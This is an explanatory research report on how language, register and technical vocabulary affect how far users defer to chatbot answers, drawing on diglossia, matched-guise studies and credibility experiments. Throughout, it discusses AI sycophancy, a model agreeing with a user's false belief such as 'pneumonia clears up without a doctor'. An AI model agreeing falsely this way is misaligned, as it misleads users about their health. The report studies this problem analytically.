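# How authoritative AI answers sound in different languages, and how far users defer to them

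## The question and the ideas it rests on

AI chatbots answer medical, legal and everyday questions in dozens of languages, and they sometimes agree with users who are wrong, a tendency researchers call sycophancy. The harm this does depends partly on how convincing the agreement sounds, and formal grammar, learned vocabulary and a confident tone carry more authority in some languages than in others. A false agreement might persuade more or fewer people in Arabic than in English. No published experiment seems to have varied false agreement, style of wording and language together and recorded what users did, so any answer has to combine evidence from linguistics, psychology and tests of AI models.

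### One false belief, two answers

Suppose a user with a fever and a bad cough tells a chatbot that pneumonia is just a heavy cold and clears up without a doctor. This is false, since pneumonia is an inflammation of the lungs, usually from an infection, and it can kill. The model might agree in plain words: "Yes, it's basically a bad cold, so rest and drink plenty." Or it might give an equally wrong answer in formal language that sounds like a doctor's: "Yes, pneumonia is a self-limiting respiratory infection and does not warrant pharmacological intervention."

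Three separate things can change when this conversation takes place in another language. The model may agree with the false belief more or less often, which is a difference in sycophancy. Its agreement may sound more or less expert to the user, which is a difference in perceived authority. Perceived authority is how expert and credible an answer seems, whether or not it is correct. The user may also be more or less likely to stay at home because of the answer. Acting on a model's answer without checking it is called reliance or deference, and it is overreliance when the answer is wrong.

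It matters to keep these apart because the same number of misled users can call for different remedies. Let *s* be the share of false beliefs that a model agrees with in a given language, and *r* the share of those agreements that users then act on. Out of 100 users who each bring a false belief, 100 × *s* × *r* act on a false agreement. With invented numbers, a language where *s* is 0.1 and *r* is 0.6 gives six such users, and so does a language where *s* is 0.2 and *r* is 0.3. In the first language users accept too much, while in the second the model agrees too readily. Perceived authority, meaning how authoritative a reader finds an answer, is not in the formula. It matters here only to the extent that it raises or lowers *r*, which experiments have to establish.

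Users' prior beliefs also complicate *r*. The user with the cough believed the falsehood before opening the chatbot, and some such users would have stayed at home anyway. To measure the effect of the chatbot's agreement, a researcher needs a comparison group of people who held the same belief but never got that agreement.

Trust is an attitude, which researchers can ask about, whereas reliance is a behaviour, which they have to observe. A person can have either without the other. A patient may trust a chatbot and still ring the clinic because a mistake about pneumonia could be dangerous. Another may doubt the answer and still follow it because it is midnight, the nearest doctor is two hours away and there is nothing else on the subject in the patient's own language. A survey that finds more trust in one country than in another therefore does not show where overreliance is worse.

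### Register, prestige and diglossia

The plain and formal answers about pneumonia differ in register, the way of using a language that suits a type of situation, such as a medical, legal or casual one. Registers also differ in prestige, the social regard that a community gives to a language, style or variety. Linguists use "variety" as a neutral word for any form of a language, whether dialect or standard. In English, the difference between one register and the next is small. For example, a speaker can use either "buy" or "purchase" in both conversation and writing.

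Some communities keep formal and everyday language much further apart. *Diglossia* (Ferguson, 1959) gave this arrangement its English name. In diglossia, a community uses two varieties of one language for different purposes. The high variety has settled rules, dictionaries and a respected literature. People learn it mostly at school and use it for most writing and formal speech. The low variety is what everyone grows up speaking. Diglossia differs from the more common case of a standard language with dialects because no part of the community uses the high variety for ordinary conversation. In Tehran, by contrast, some people speak something close to standard Persian at home.

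Ferguson built the definition from four cases, and hazarded a forecast for each, to about the year 2150.

| Community | High variety | Low variety | Forecast made in 1959 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | Classical Arabic | Regional spoken Arabic, such as Egyptian | Several regional standards, each from a low variety with many high words |
| Swiss German | Standard German | Swiss German dialects | Relative stability |
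| Haiti | French | Haitian Creole | One standard, from the Creole of Port-au-Prince |
| Greek | Katharevousa | Demotic | One standard, from the speech of Athens with many high words |

The two varieties are used in strictly separate situations. People use the high variety for sermons, political speeches, university lectures and news broadcasts, and the low one for chat with family and friends, instructions to servants and folk literature. They will read a newspaper aloud in the high variety and then discuss it in the low one. An outsider who gives a formal speech in fluent low variety looks ridiculous, and so does a local who uses the high variety while shopping.

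Several of Ferguson's observations bear on how users might receive an expert-sounding answer. Many speakers prefer to hear a lecture or a political speech in the high variety even when they would understand it better in the low one. Readers may also admire a writer for using a classical expression that the average educated person would have to look up. Technical terms often exist only in the high variety, because people rarely discuss technical subjects in the low one. A chatbot explaining lung disease in everyday Egyptian Arabic would presumably have to borrow those terms or paraphrase them.

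Ferguson relied mainly on personal experience, without experimental evidence, and described the paper's remarks as impressionistic. The paper also describes the 1950s, and Greek has changed a great deal since. Greece's military regime fell in 1974, the state made Demotic the sole standard language in 1976, and Katharevousa has now almost gone out of use. Ferguson's forecast had allowed two centuries for roughly that outcome, but it took seventeen years. Greek still has formal and casual registers, as English does, but it no longer has the old split, so it is no longer a living example of diglossia.

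The label "high" can mislead about esteem as well. Ferguson held that speakers in all four communities regard the high variety as superior, but noted that using it in conversation seemed disloyal in Switzerland and Haiti and merely pedantic in the Arab world and Greece. Swiss German, the low variety in his scheme, is hardly a low-prestige language in Switzerland today, and Haiti now recognises Creole as a standard language. So a variety's function and its prestige need to be measured separately. Later linguists also widened the term "diglossia" to cover pairs of unrelated languages, which Ferguson had deliberately left out, such as French and Wolof in Senegal, where Wolof is the language of daily life.

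Vocabulary is separate from variety, since a technical word can be hard or easy to understand within the same register. The illness in the example, "pneumonia", is an opaque term in English. It comes from the Greek for lung, but an ordinary English speaker can't break it into parts and has to have learned what it means. German "Lungenentzündung" is a transparent term, because it joins *Lunge* (lung) to *Entzündung* (inflammation). German doctors also use "Pneumonie", so a model writing in German can choose between the two, while English has no everyday equivalent of "Lungenentzündung". A German user who reads that a "Lungenentzündung" is just a heavy cold can see the word for lung in the name, though this may not make them more sceptical.

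### The matched-guise test

If a listener finds a Frenchman less impressive than an Englishman, the cause might be the language, their voices, or what they said. The standard way to separate these is the matched-guise test, in which people judge the same content in two languages or varieties of a language, usually spoken by the same person. Wallace Lambert, a psychologist in Montreal, devised it with three colleagues and published it in 1960. Montreal was a good place to try it because, as Kircher (2014) recounts in *Thirty Years After Bill 101*, an English-speaking minority then held a disproportionate share of the well-paid jobs there, and French speakers had to learn English to get ahead.

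The procedure, which Soukup quotes at length in *On matching speaker (dis)guises*, began with two and a half minutes of philosophical prose in French and a fluent English translation. Four bilingual men each recorded both versions, and two other men recorded one version each, as practice and filler. The researchers played the ten recordings in alternating languages, with each man's two recordings as far apart as possible. The 130 listeners were English-speaking and French-speaking students with an average age of eighteen and a half. The researchers assumed that the students believed they were hearing ten different people.

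Listeners rated each voice for traits such as intelligence and dependability, on six-point scales from "very little" to "very much". The researchers then compared each man's ratings in English and French. In an example from Preston's *Evaluational Reactions to English, Canadian French and European French Voices* (1963), a listener who rated a speaker three points higher for intelligence in English than in French produced a score of +3. Because the speaker and the message were the same, the researchers attributed such differences to attitudes towards English and French Canadians.

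Both groups of students rated the English voices more favourably overall, and the French speakers favoured them by a wider margin than the English speakers did. In Schiffman's summary of the study, though, the French speakers rated the French voices higher for kindness and religiosity. Students' ratings generally had low correlations with their attitudes, which the researchers measured separately. Lambert and colleagues concluded that the ratings reflected stereotypes common to the whole city more than the prejudices of individuals.

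Later researchers sorted the traits into status, which covers traits like intelligence, education and leadership, and solidarity, which covers traits like warmth and likeability. Perceived authority is much closer to status, so an answer's language could make it seem more authoritative even as the reader likes it less. The status result has also lasted. Quebec's Charter of the French Language, known as Bill 101, made French the main language of work and education in 1977. When Kircher tested 147 Montreal students thirty years later, they gave French some status and English significantly more, whatever their own mother tongue. Laur (2016), in *Evaluational reactions to spoken French and English in Montreal*, reports a 2004 test on a representative sample of the city rather than a convenience sample of students. The test was designed to measure how far language group accounts for people's reactions,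 and Laur concluded that some earlier interpretations need adjusting.

Kircher also gave the same students a questionnaire. When asked openly, they seemed to recognise that attachment to French was socially desirable. But their voice ratings, which they gave without knowing what the researcher was studying, leaned towards English on solidarity as well. This is a good reason to be wary of surveys that ask people how much they trust an AI model in their own language.

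At its best, the method keeps the speaker and the message the same and varies only the language, along with whatever listeners associate with its speakers. The original study fell somewhat short of that. Preston, who repeated it at McGill University with eight speakers and 172 students, listed several weaknesses. All the original speakers were men. One spoke Parisian French and another the French of the "bush", while every English recording was in middle-class Montreal English. A priest helped to present the study to the French-speaking students. A person's voice may also change when they switch languages, in which case listeners no longer hear the same voice in both.

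Preston's results were much less tidy than those of 1960. English-speaking students tended to prefer the men in English and the women in French. French-speaking students mostly rated Canadian French below English but European French above it, so "French" had no single level of prestige even in one city. With one exception, the comparisons showed almost twice as many significant differences between speakers as between languages, so the speaker seems to have mattered more than the language.

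Typed answers remove the voice, but few matched-guise studies have used writing. Soukup counted at least thirty-six such studies between 2000 and 2010, of which six used written guises. The disguise may matter less than researchers have assumed. Soukup points out that Lambert and colleagues offered no direct evidence that their listeners were fooled, and describes a pilot in Oman in which a young man recognised his aunt in both recordings. He still rated her as sounding much less educated and a little more likeable in Baluchi, a minority language there, than in Arabic. One listener is very weak evidence, but the case is helpful for studying AI because chatbot users generally know that the same model writes every language, and a test that hid this would be less realistic than one that didn't.

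The test has two remaining limits, both more serious for AI answers than for philosophical prose. First, translation changes more than the language. In a German version of the formal answer about pneumonia, a transparent term may replace an opaque one, and the phrases that signal confidence change too. An Arabic version will probably be in the high variety. A difference in ratings between the two versions would be real, but the researcher could not tell which of these changes had caused it without varying them one at a time within each language. Second, the test records only impressions. The Montreal listeners did not have to act on the passage they heard, and someone who rates a speaker as highly intelligent may still not rely on that speaker when deciding whether to see a doctor.

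### Five explanations

If users act on false agreement more often in one language than in another, there are five main possible explanations, and more than one can be true.

1. A prestigious variety lends authority: readers associate the variety of lectures and news broadcasts with learning, and carry that over to an answer written in it.
2. Hard technical words lend authority: an opaque term sounds expert to people who cannot take it apart, and languages differ in how many such terms a layperson meets.
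3. Certainty words mean different things in different languages: readers vary in how much confidence they take from an epistemic marker, a phrase that signals how sure the speaker is, whether it is a hedge ("I think") or a strengthener ("it is definitely").
4. The model itself behaves differently: it may agree wrongly more often in some languages, or word its answers more confidently there.
5. The difference lies in the speakers: communities vary in their attitudes to AI and to experts, and in what else they can consult, whatever the wording of the answer.

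## First view: a prestigious variety lends authority

In a diglossic community, people hear the high variety mostly from teachers, preachers, judges and newsreaders. An Arabic speaker may reasonably come to treat fluent Standard Arabic as a sign of education, because people usually need years of schooling to write it well. A language model needs no such schooling, and it writes just as fluently when it agrees with a user that pneumonia needs no doctor as when it corrects that belief. On this view, users associate an assistant that writes only the high variety with teachers and preachers, and so find its false agreements more credible than their content warrants.

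The argument depends on readers still connecting the high variety with serious matters. The spread of dialect in public writing on social media seems not to have weakened that connection much. Al Hussen and Shormani (2025), in *Digital diglossia*, sorted 10,000 public Arabic posts, half from X and half from Facebook, into Standard and colloquial. Standard Arabic accounted for 75% of political posts on X and 70% on Facebook, and for 57% and 71% of science posts. Its share of posts made for fun was 14% on X and 2% on Facebook. Many of the posts came from news organisations such as Al Jazeera and BBC Arabic, so the figures describe what people read more than what they write, but the argument is about what they read. Dialect has made inroads in other subjects. Most business posts on both platforms were colloquial, as were about two thirds of Facebook posts about culture.

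If prestige makes a variety credible, even people who feel more at home in the low variety should find the same content more credible in the high one, because they went to the same schools and learned the same ranking of the two. If people simply favoured their own group, each group would believe whoever sounds most like itself.

### Robots that speak Arabic

The experiment closest to the Arabic case used robots and built on an earlier one in English. In that earlier study, *Rhetorical Robots*, Andrist, Spannan and Mutlu (2013) asked 48 native English speakers in Madison, Wisconsin, to plan a tour of a fictional city. At each of ten steps, two Lego robots each described one of two similar landmarks, and the participant chose which to visit. The researchers varied how knowledgeable and how eloquent each robot seemed. A knowledgeable robot gave four facts about a landmark, while a less knowledgeable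 one gave two. An eloquent robot's script used three of five features of expert speech: goodwill towards the listener, mentions of having advised others, metaphors, orderly presentation and fluent delivery. A plain script used none. For example, the eloquent script said a cathedral's towers were "as tall as the clouds on some days", while the plain one had the robot pause for a second and a half between sentences about the high towers.

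Of the landmarks participants chose, 66% were described with four facts and 34% with two, while 57% were described eloquently and 43% plainly. These figures understate both effects, because the two robots were equally knowledgeable in a third of the pairings and equally eloquent in another third. When the robots differed, participants chose the more knowledgeable one about 74% of the time and the more eloquent one about 60% of the time.

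Eloquence changed what participants did, but they didn't rate the eloquent robots as significantly more trustworthy. They did rate them as more competent and persuasive, and they found an eloquent robot that gave two facts about as persuasive as a plain one that gave four. Andrist and colleagues warned that a robot that sounds expert about prescription drugs but has little information about them could do harm. Their own robots gave no false advice, though, and a poor choice of cathedral would do a tourist little harm.

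Andrist and Mutlu then worked with Ziadee, Boukaram and colleagues on *Effects of Culture on the Credibility of Robot Speech* (2015). Their first study, with 96 participants, compared Arabic-speaking robots in Lebanon with English-speaking robots in the United States, and found that rhetorical cues mattered more for credibility in Arabic. This doesn't directly support the prestige view, because a speaker can be eloquent in dialect or dull in Standard Arabic. The two groups also differed in both country and language, so either could explain the result.

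The second study, with 32 participants, did compare varieties. Some robots spoke Modern Standard Arabic, the present-day form of the high variety, and others spoke the local dialect. Knowledge and rhetoric both mattered more in the dialect. A simple prestige account predicts that Standard Arabic makes any speaker more credible, but it doesn't explain why knowledge and rhetoric would matter more in dialect.

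The result fits a subtler version of the prestige view, in which listeners give a speaker of Standard Arabic credit from the start but give a dialect speaker credit only for facts and good phrasing. If so, people would distinguish good advice from thin advice less sharply when it comes in the high variety, which would increase the risk of false agreement. But prestige may have nothing to do with the result. People may follow their home variety more closely, and so notice and respond to more of what a speaker says in it.

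Comparing the robots that gave few facts and used no rhetoric would help test this. If listeners find Standard Arabic more credible from the start, the Standard Arabic robot should do better than the dialect one, whereas if the result is due to attention, the two should do about equally badly. Thirty-two people are too few to settle this with much confidence. Lebanon is also an unusual place to measure the standing of Standard Arabic, since many schools there teach mathematics and science in French or English.

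### An assistant that imitates its users

The best evidence on text from a language model, and on what users do in response, comes from an American experiment. In *Not Like Us, Hunty*, Basoah, Reinecke and colleagues (2025) recruited 498 speakers of African American English, a variety with its own grammar and sound system spoken mainly by Black Americans, and 487 users of Queer slang, the in-group vocabulary of LGBTQ+ people in the United States. Each participant watched two short videos full of easily missed details and then answered very hard questions about them, such as what colour watch a woman had been wearing. An agent offered help in standard American English after one video and in the participant's own variety after the other.

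Each offer paired a friendly phrase with a moderately confident one and left out the answer. Participants chose either to accept the agent's response unseen or to work out the question alone, and their reliance score was the share of offers they accepted. This isolates the wording, because nobody could judge whether an answer was plausible. It also means that nobody had to accept a false statement.

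Speakers of African American English relied slightly more on the standard-English agent (*d* = 0.12) and trusted it more (*d* = 0.19). The statistic *d* is the gap between two averages in standard deviations, and 0.2 is conventionally considered a small effect. The gap was wider when participants were asked which agent they preferred (*d* = 0.44). Users of Queer slang showed no significant difference in trust (*d* = −0.03) or reliance (*d* = 0.08, *p* = 0.09, above the usual threshold of 0.05), although the paper's abstract suggests that both groups relied more on standard English.

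Prestige seems to explain the first result, particularly since the participants themselves speak the less prestigious variety. Some of their comments also suggest this. One participant wrote that the standard agent "sounds like an intelligent being", while the other agent seemed not to know "proper English".

Awkward imitation could also explain these results, though. GPT-4 produced the African American English phrases by translating standard ones. Basoah and colleagues kept only those that at least four out of five checkers recognised as that variety, yet some participants still found the result unnatural or felt that it mocked Black culture. One objected to an AI using such language at all, especially if its programmer wasn't Black. Basoah and colleagues attribute the preference for standard English mainly to the model's failure to use African American English naturally and respectfully.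 On that account, the preference reflects a poor imitation rather than any authority gained from standard English. The published figures may even understate the effect of the poor imitation, because the statistical tests cover only the roughly 400 people in each group who accepted that the agent was using the intended variety. This probably excluded some of the people who found the imitation least convincing.

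If standard English adds authority, an assistant that switches to everyday speech should mislead slightly fewer people when it is wrong. If the imitation merely puts people off, a better imitation would remove that protection and might even make users more trusting than before. A study could test which account is right by adding an agent whose lines were written by people who grew up with the variety, and telling participants so. If the standard agent kept its lead, the case for prestige would be much stronger.

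The Queer slang group is a partial check, since their variety differs from standard English mostly in vocabulary and most people learn it well after childhood. These participants felt more of a personal connection with the slang-using agent (*d* = 0.23) but did not rely on it more, so connection alone doesn't seem to have increased reliance. They also complained of exaggerated slang and mockery, so awkward imitation can't fully explain the difference between the groups.

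### Accents and dialects

*From accent to content* (2025) avoided the imitation problem by using recordings of women from Madrid and the Canary Islands, who read short news items in their own accents. The Madrid accent has more prestige in Spain, and broadcasters in the Canaries long had to train themselves out of their own. The analysis covered 158 listeners, half from each region, who each heard 40 items and rated how authentic they seemed from 0 to 5. The researchers had invented every item, so in effect they measured how much an accent helps false news seem authentic.

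The Madrid accent helped very little, with an average rating of 3.12 against 3.04 for the Canarian one. The gap was much the same for listeners from both regions, which fits prestige better than listeners favouring their own accent. But it only just reached significance (*p* = 0.046), and sometimes missed it when the researchers changed their rule for excluding people who had lived away from home. The Bayes factor, which compares how well the data fit an effect and no effect, was 0.825, very slightly in favour of no effect. Each accent also had only two readers, so differences between their individual voices could have produced a gap this small.

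In an earlier Spanish study, *On the effects of regional accents on memory and credibility*, Frances, Costa and Baus (2018) ran three experiments comparing a local accent with that of native speakers from a Latin American country. The accent made no difference to how well people remembered a message, how credible they found it, or the size of the illusory truth effect, the tendency to believe a statement more after hearing it before. They concluded that an easily understood accent does not seem to harm a message merely by marking the speaker as an outsider.

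This null result is only weak evidence against the prestige view. As *From accent to content* points out, Frances and colleagues deliberately chose accents of roughly equal prestige, so any effect of prestige would have been hard to detect. Their trivia statements were also shorter than the news items, so listeners heard less of each accent. The null result does count against the idea that people generally believe speakers with their own accent more.

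*Ick bin een Berlina*, a German study, complicates this view. In it, 120 native German speakers watched an online video of a small humanoid robot speaking either standard German or the Berlin dialect. Participants who said they spoke the dialect well tended to find the dialect-speaking robot more trustworthy. Ratings of the standard-German robot's competence also rose with self-reported dialect skill, but only after the researchers controlled for demographic differences. These are correlations within each version of the video, so they don't show that either variety is rated higher overall. The device people watched on also affected their ratings.

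Still, if the Berlin result holds up, people can trust a speaker more for using a low-prestige variety they share, but the African American English speakers trusted their own variety less. The two studies do not necessarily conflict, because a robot with a Berlin accent may seem friendly to a Berliner, while a machine that imitates a stigmatised minority can seem insulting to its members. The effect probably depends on who is listening and how they interpret the choice of variety.

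### High or merely fitting?

Readers may be responding to how well a register suits the occasion, regardless of its prestige. Chaves, Egbert and colleagues tested this for written English in *Chatbots language design* (2021), before today's assistants existed. They collected answers that three professional tourist advisers in Flagstaff, Arizona, had typed to visitors, and rewrote them to match the grammar of a collection of dialogues for learners of English, keeping the information the same. The rewritten answers were chattier, with more contractions and uses of "you", but they also used formal connectors such as "however" more often.

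The researchers told 178 people that a chatbot had produced the answers, and asked them to choose the one that was more appropriate, was more credible or gave the better experience. Participants generally preferred the advisers' original wording. The results don't fit a simple ranking from casual to formal, because contractions and words like "however" both made an answer less credible. One participant explained that an answer about parking got to the next sentence more directly without "however", so the more formal connector apparently made that answer worse.

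Awkward imitation may be a cause here too. A professional wrote the originals, while a semi-automatic process produced the rewritten versions. In a separate check of naturalness and quality, the rewritten answers drew 255 negative ratings and the originals 180, though the differences were not statistically significant. The grammatical features also predicted people's choices only slightly better than always guessing the original. The experiment is therefore better evidence that readers notice register than that they prefer answers because the register fits.

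Even so, the idea of fit explains several of the earlier results. Some speakers of African American English said that the standard agent sounded normal for an AI. They may have relied on it because people expect machines to write standard English, not because standard English impressed them. In Ferguson's example, a local who uses the high variety while shopping looks ridiculous because the variety, though prestigious, doesn't fit the setting.

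For the false answer about pneumonia, the two accounts make the same prediction. People expect medical explanations in a formal register, so Standard Arabic would be both the prestigious choice and the fitting one. The predictions differ when the occasion is informal. Suppose an Egyptian user asks in dialect whether rice left on the counter for a day is safe to eat, and the assistant wrongly agrees that it is. The agreement should be more convincing in Standard Arabic if prestige matters most, and in Egyptian if fit matters most. If fit matters most, a reply in Standard Arabic, which is used for news bulletins, might even make the user suspicious. An experiment that crossed variety with occasion could distinguish the two accounts. It would also have to allow for the possibility that prestige created the expectations, since people expect medical Arabic to be Standard partly because of Standard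 Arabic's prestige.

### Which variety models favour

The prestige view also assumes that assistants write the high variety, and language models do tend to favour it. In *Some Dialects Are More Equal Than Others*, Eida, Dolan and colleagues (2026) compared the probabilities that five openly available models assign to matching sentences in different kinds of Arabic. A higher probability means the sentence is more like the text the model learned from. Four of the five models gave higher probabilities to Standard Arabic than to the Arabic of three Egyptian cities. The exception had extra training on Egyptian text.

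Within Egypt, the models favoured the speech of educated people in Cairo over Sa'idi, the dialect of the south, which many Egyptians associate with the countryside and little schooling. Eida and colleagues took sentences from a Sa'idi collection and swapped in Cairene features, usually one at a time. Four models ranked the Cairene version first about 80% of the time, although the rest of the sentence was often still Sa'idi. The fifth, Llama 3.1, did so about 50% of the time. When the Cairene version came first, the models nearly always ranked the Sa'idi one above a version with meaningless forms, so they were not treating Sa'idi as gibberish.

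This is the same order of prestige that the human evidence would suggest, but a model could learn it without any notion of prestige. Models learn from written text, and more of it is in prestigious varieties, partly because speakers of stigmatised ones avoid writing them online. The preference also had only a modest effect on accuracy. In multiple-choice tests, replacing one Cairene feature with its Sa'idi equivalent lowered accuracy by less than two percentage points in every comparison, and replacing several lowered it by at most about four. All the models were small, with at most 13 billion parameters, and a preference for Standard Arabic sentences does not mean that a larger assistant will answer a dialect speaker in Standard Arabic.

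The larger assistants seem more flexible. *Beyond Fluency* (2026), by Al-Sumaidaee, Abdoli and colleagues at the AI company Perle, tested Claude Opus 5, Gemini 3.7, GPT-5.6 and Kimi K3 on 31 questions in Saudi dialect, most of which asked what local expressions meant. Native speakers found 466 errors in the answers, but only 21 (4.5%) involved drifting into another language or variety, such as English or Standard Arabic. GPT-5.6 never drifted. The largest category, with 37.3% of the errors, was misleading or unclear framing, which included using the wrong register or mixing formal and informal language.

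The 4.5% probably understates how often Standard Arabic intrudes, because the line between the two categories is blurred. Al-Sumaidaee and colleagues treat a grammatical Standard Arabic gloss of a Saudi idiom as a framing error. Questions about slang also invite slang in reply, and a question about a chest infection might get a more formal answer. Even so, the leading models no longer seem to write only in the high variety. Since an assistant can reply in dialect to a user who writes in dialect, the authority an answer gains from its variety may depend on how the user wrote. Whether the assistant also agrees more readily with users who write formally is a separate question.

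### How large the effect is, and which way it runs

The standard variety seems to have a small advantage when people judge competence or credibility, and no consistent advantage when they judge trust. The Madrid accent raised the scores of the invented news items by 0.08 points on a scale of 0 to 5. In the only one of these experiments that measured reliance on text from a language model, the standard variety had an advantage of 0.12 standard deviations in one group and no significant advantage in the other.

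If people's acceptance rates have a standard deviation of 30 percentage points, an advantage of 0.12 standard deviations is about 3.6 points. In the earlier example, the model agrees with 20% of false beliefs and users act on 30% of those agreements, so 6 users in 100 are misled. If users acted on 33.6% instead, about 6.7 in 100 would be misled. That is less than one extra person in 100, but it would still be many people across millions of conversations.

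The figure could be well off for Arabic. Nobody grows up speaking Standard Arabic, whereas many Americans speak Standard English at home, so the contrast between varieties is sharper in Arabic and the advantage might be larger. It might also be smaller or even negative, since a reader may follow an everyday explanation more easily or find a formal one out of place. The Lebanese study is the only one here that compared the high and low varieties of Arabic. Its result was about how much knowledge and rhetoric mattered in each, which gives no reason to assume that Standard Arabic makes every answer more convincing.

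## Second view: hard technical words lend authority

Hard technical words might lend an answer authority whatever variety it is written in. The argument is that languages build their technical words differently, so laypeople meet many more opaque terms in some than in others. Opaque terms keep lay readers from checking a claim against what they already know, and readers who can't check a claim defer to whoever made it. If all this is true, a false agreement full of medical terms should mislead more people in English, where such terms mostly come from Greek and Latin, than in German or Japanese.

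### Greek in English, Chinese in Japanese

The word "opacity" is itself hard to understand. The New World, a British weekly, compares it with the German "Undurchsichtigkeit", whose parts correspond to "un-through-sight-y-hood". A German child who hears that word for the first time can work out roughly what it means, but an English-speaking child can't do the same with "opacity".

The education researcher David Corson called this obstacle in English the "lexical bar". In Simon Smith's summary, members of some social classes never learn the words for abstract and technical thought, so they don't get full access to what schools teach. In *The learning and use of academic English words* (1997), Corson argued that academic success depends on this Graeco-Latin vocabulary, which many children hardly meet outside school. Smith adds that many native speakers treat frequent use of such words as a sign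 of education, or even of class.

Latin-based words do seem to be harder in some ways. In *German in childhood and Latin in adolescence*, Hernandez, Ronderos and colleagues (2021) combined data on how quickly and accurately people recognise English words with data on the ages at which they learn them. They found that people learn Germanic words earlier than Latin-based ones and recognise them more accurately, though also more slowly. But Corson's theory is about who succeeds at school. It doesn't imply that people who haven't mastered these words believe whoever uses them, and they might just as easily resent their use.

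The Japanese linguist Takao Suzuki claimed that Japanese largely avoids the problem. Japanese forms many technical words from Chinese characters, or kanji, and most characters also stand for an everyday Japanese word. Suzuki's best-developed example was "Pithecanthropus", an old name for an early human ancestor, from the Greek for "ape" and "human". The Japanese equivalent is 猿人, pronounced *enjin*. Readers who have never seen the word will know the first character from *saru* (ape) and the second from *hito* (human), and can work out that it means "ape-man".

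Working out a Japanese technical word from its characters is harder than it sounds. In *The Japanese Pithecanthropus* (2023), dalla Chiesa traced the steps a reader would need to understand each of eleven compounds. The method gave the right meaning for most of them, including petroleum and chlorophyll. It failed for protein, 蛋白質, whose characters suggest a component of egg white and give no hint that the word covers a whole class of molecules. Even the successes depended on a reader who knew every meaning of each character and every other compound containing it. Real readers know far less, so the true success rate must be much lower. Someone who has never heard of human evolution would probably take 猿人 (pithecanthropus) to mean a brutish person who looks like an ape.

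J. Marshall Unger, another linguist of Japanese, has criticised the broader belief that Chinese characters convey meaning without going through language at all. Yee's 2004 review describes Unger's *Ideogram* as a rebuttal of this and related myths. In *Literacy and Script Reform in Occupation Japan*, Unger also recovered data from an experiment during the Allied occupation that challenge common beliefs about what kanji do for readers. Unger's work suggests that characters help readers only to the extent that they already know the words those characters stand for. It doesn't refute Suzuki outright, because Suzuki's reader does rely on language, through the words *saru* and *hito*.

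Medical language is a more practical test than fossils. *Suggestions for How to Make Medical Language More Easily Understandable* (National Institute for Japanese Language, 2009) describes a national survey in which more than 80% of people said that doctors use words they would like rephrased or explained. *Issues in Medical Terminology for Better Medical Communication* (Yoshioka, Aizawa and Asahi, 2007) reports that people especially wanted this for foreign loanwords, abbreviations in Roman letters, and words made from Chinese characters, the kind Suzuki thought readable.

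Some of the misunderstandings come from the characters themselves. The word 治験 (*chiken*) means a clinical trial, and its characters mean roughly "cure" and "test". The institute found that 16.0% of people thought it meant trying out a treatment on a patient to see if it suited them, a sensible but wrong reading of the characters. Another 14.2% thought it meant getting free medicine. Anaemia is 貧血 (*hinketsu*), literally "poor blood", and Suzuki included it in a discussion of easily understood blood terms. But Backhaus reports in *Even Japanese don't understand doctor-speak* (2009) that many Japanese people think it just means feeling dizzy on standing up. Patients with anaemia may therefore underestimate their condition.

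The institute's comment on 炎症 (*enshō*, "inflammation") is even more awkward for the argument. The institute calls it a convenient word that leaves many patients feeling they have more or less understood, whether or not they have. Readers can at least notice that they don't understand an opaque word, but they may miss this when the word seems clear.

The linguist Tanaka, whose work the CSEAS Newsletter discusses in *Kanji*, does not share Suzuki's view of kanji as a public convenience. Tanaka describes difficult written Japanese as "intellectual armor" that has historically kept knowledge from outsiders. On this account, Japanese has its own lexical bar.

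### One false answer in four languages

The formal answer about pneumonia at the start of this report was "Yes, pneumonia is a self-limiting respiratory infection and does not warrant pharmacological intervention." The table gives one plausible rendering of each technical term in four languages, with a guess at whether an ordinary adult reader could work out its meaning from its parts. The table illustrates the argument but is not data, and a model could choose other words.

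| English | German | Japanese | Arabic |
|---|---|---|---|
| pneumonia: no | *Lungenentzündung*, "lung inflammation": yes | 肺炎 (*haien*), "lung flame": partly | *iltihāb ri'awī*, "lung inflammation": yes |
| self-limiting: yes | *selbstlimitierend*, "self-limiting": yes | 自己限定性 (*jiko gentei-sei*), "self-limiting quality": yes | *maḥdūda dhātiyyan*, "limited by itself": yes |
| respiratory infection: partly | *Atemwegsinfektion*, "airway infection": mostly | 呼吸器感染症 (*kokyūki kansenshō*), "breathing-organ infection": mostly | *ʿadwā tanaffusiyya*, "breathing infection": yes |
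| pharmacological intervention: partly | *medikamentöse Behandlung*, "treatment with medicine": yes | 薬物療法 (*yakubutsu ryōhō*), "drug treatment": yes | *tadakhkhul dawāʾī*, "intervention with medicine": yes |

English is the most opaque of the three, as it must be for the argument to hold. The German column would be about as hard as the English if the model chose *Pneumonie* and *respiratorische Infektion*, which are also good German. The Japanese column assumes that the user sees the characters. A voice assistant would say *haien* without showing them, and the institute noted that people who hear *chiken* may not think of the right ones.

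Arabic is the most useful case because the two views lead to different predictions about it. If prestige lends authority, the Arabic answer should sound especially convincing, because its technical terms belong to Standard Arabic. But those terms come from familiar roots, with *iltihāb* related to the word for flame and *dawāʾī* to the ordinary word for medicine. If terms lend authority by being hard to understand, the Arabic answer should be less convincing than the English one.

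The example also exposes a gap in the argument, because readers can understand a term without being able to check a claim that uses it. "Self-limiting" is the false part of the claim, and it is fairly easy to understand in all four languages. German readers can see from the word *Lungenentzündung* that their lungs are inflamed, but they may suppose that an inflamed lung gets better with rest, as a sprained ankle does. The name would help them only if its parts contradicted the claim, for instance if they were told that a *Lungenentzündung* affects only the throat. Most false medical claims don't contradict the name of the illness, and readers need medical knowledge beyond the name to judge whether an illness needs a doctor.

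### Who judges and who defers

The last step, from being unable to judge a claim to accepting it, needs more care. Suppose that a share *c* of users judge a false agreement for themselves, and that a share *a* of those users act on it. The others feel unable to judge, and a share *d* of them act on it. Total reliance is then

*r* = *ca* + (1 − *c*)*d*.

Hard words presumably lower *c*. That raises *r* only if *d* is larger than *a*, meaning that people who don't trust their own judgement go along with the answer more often than people who do. Suppose, with invented numbers, that *a* is 0.3 and hard wording cuts *c* from 0.6 to 0.2. If *d* is 0.4, reliance rises from 0.34 to 0.38. If *d* is 0.2, it falls from 0.26 to 0.22. Jargon could therefore do harm or good, and the argument assumes that it does harm.

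The best evidence contradicts this view. In *The seduction of easiness*, Scharrer, Bromme and colleagues (2012) found that easy scientific texts were more persuasive to laypeople and made them overestimate how well they could evaluate the claims. Psychologists now call this the easiness effect.

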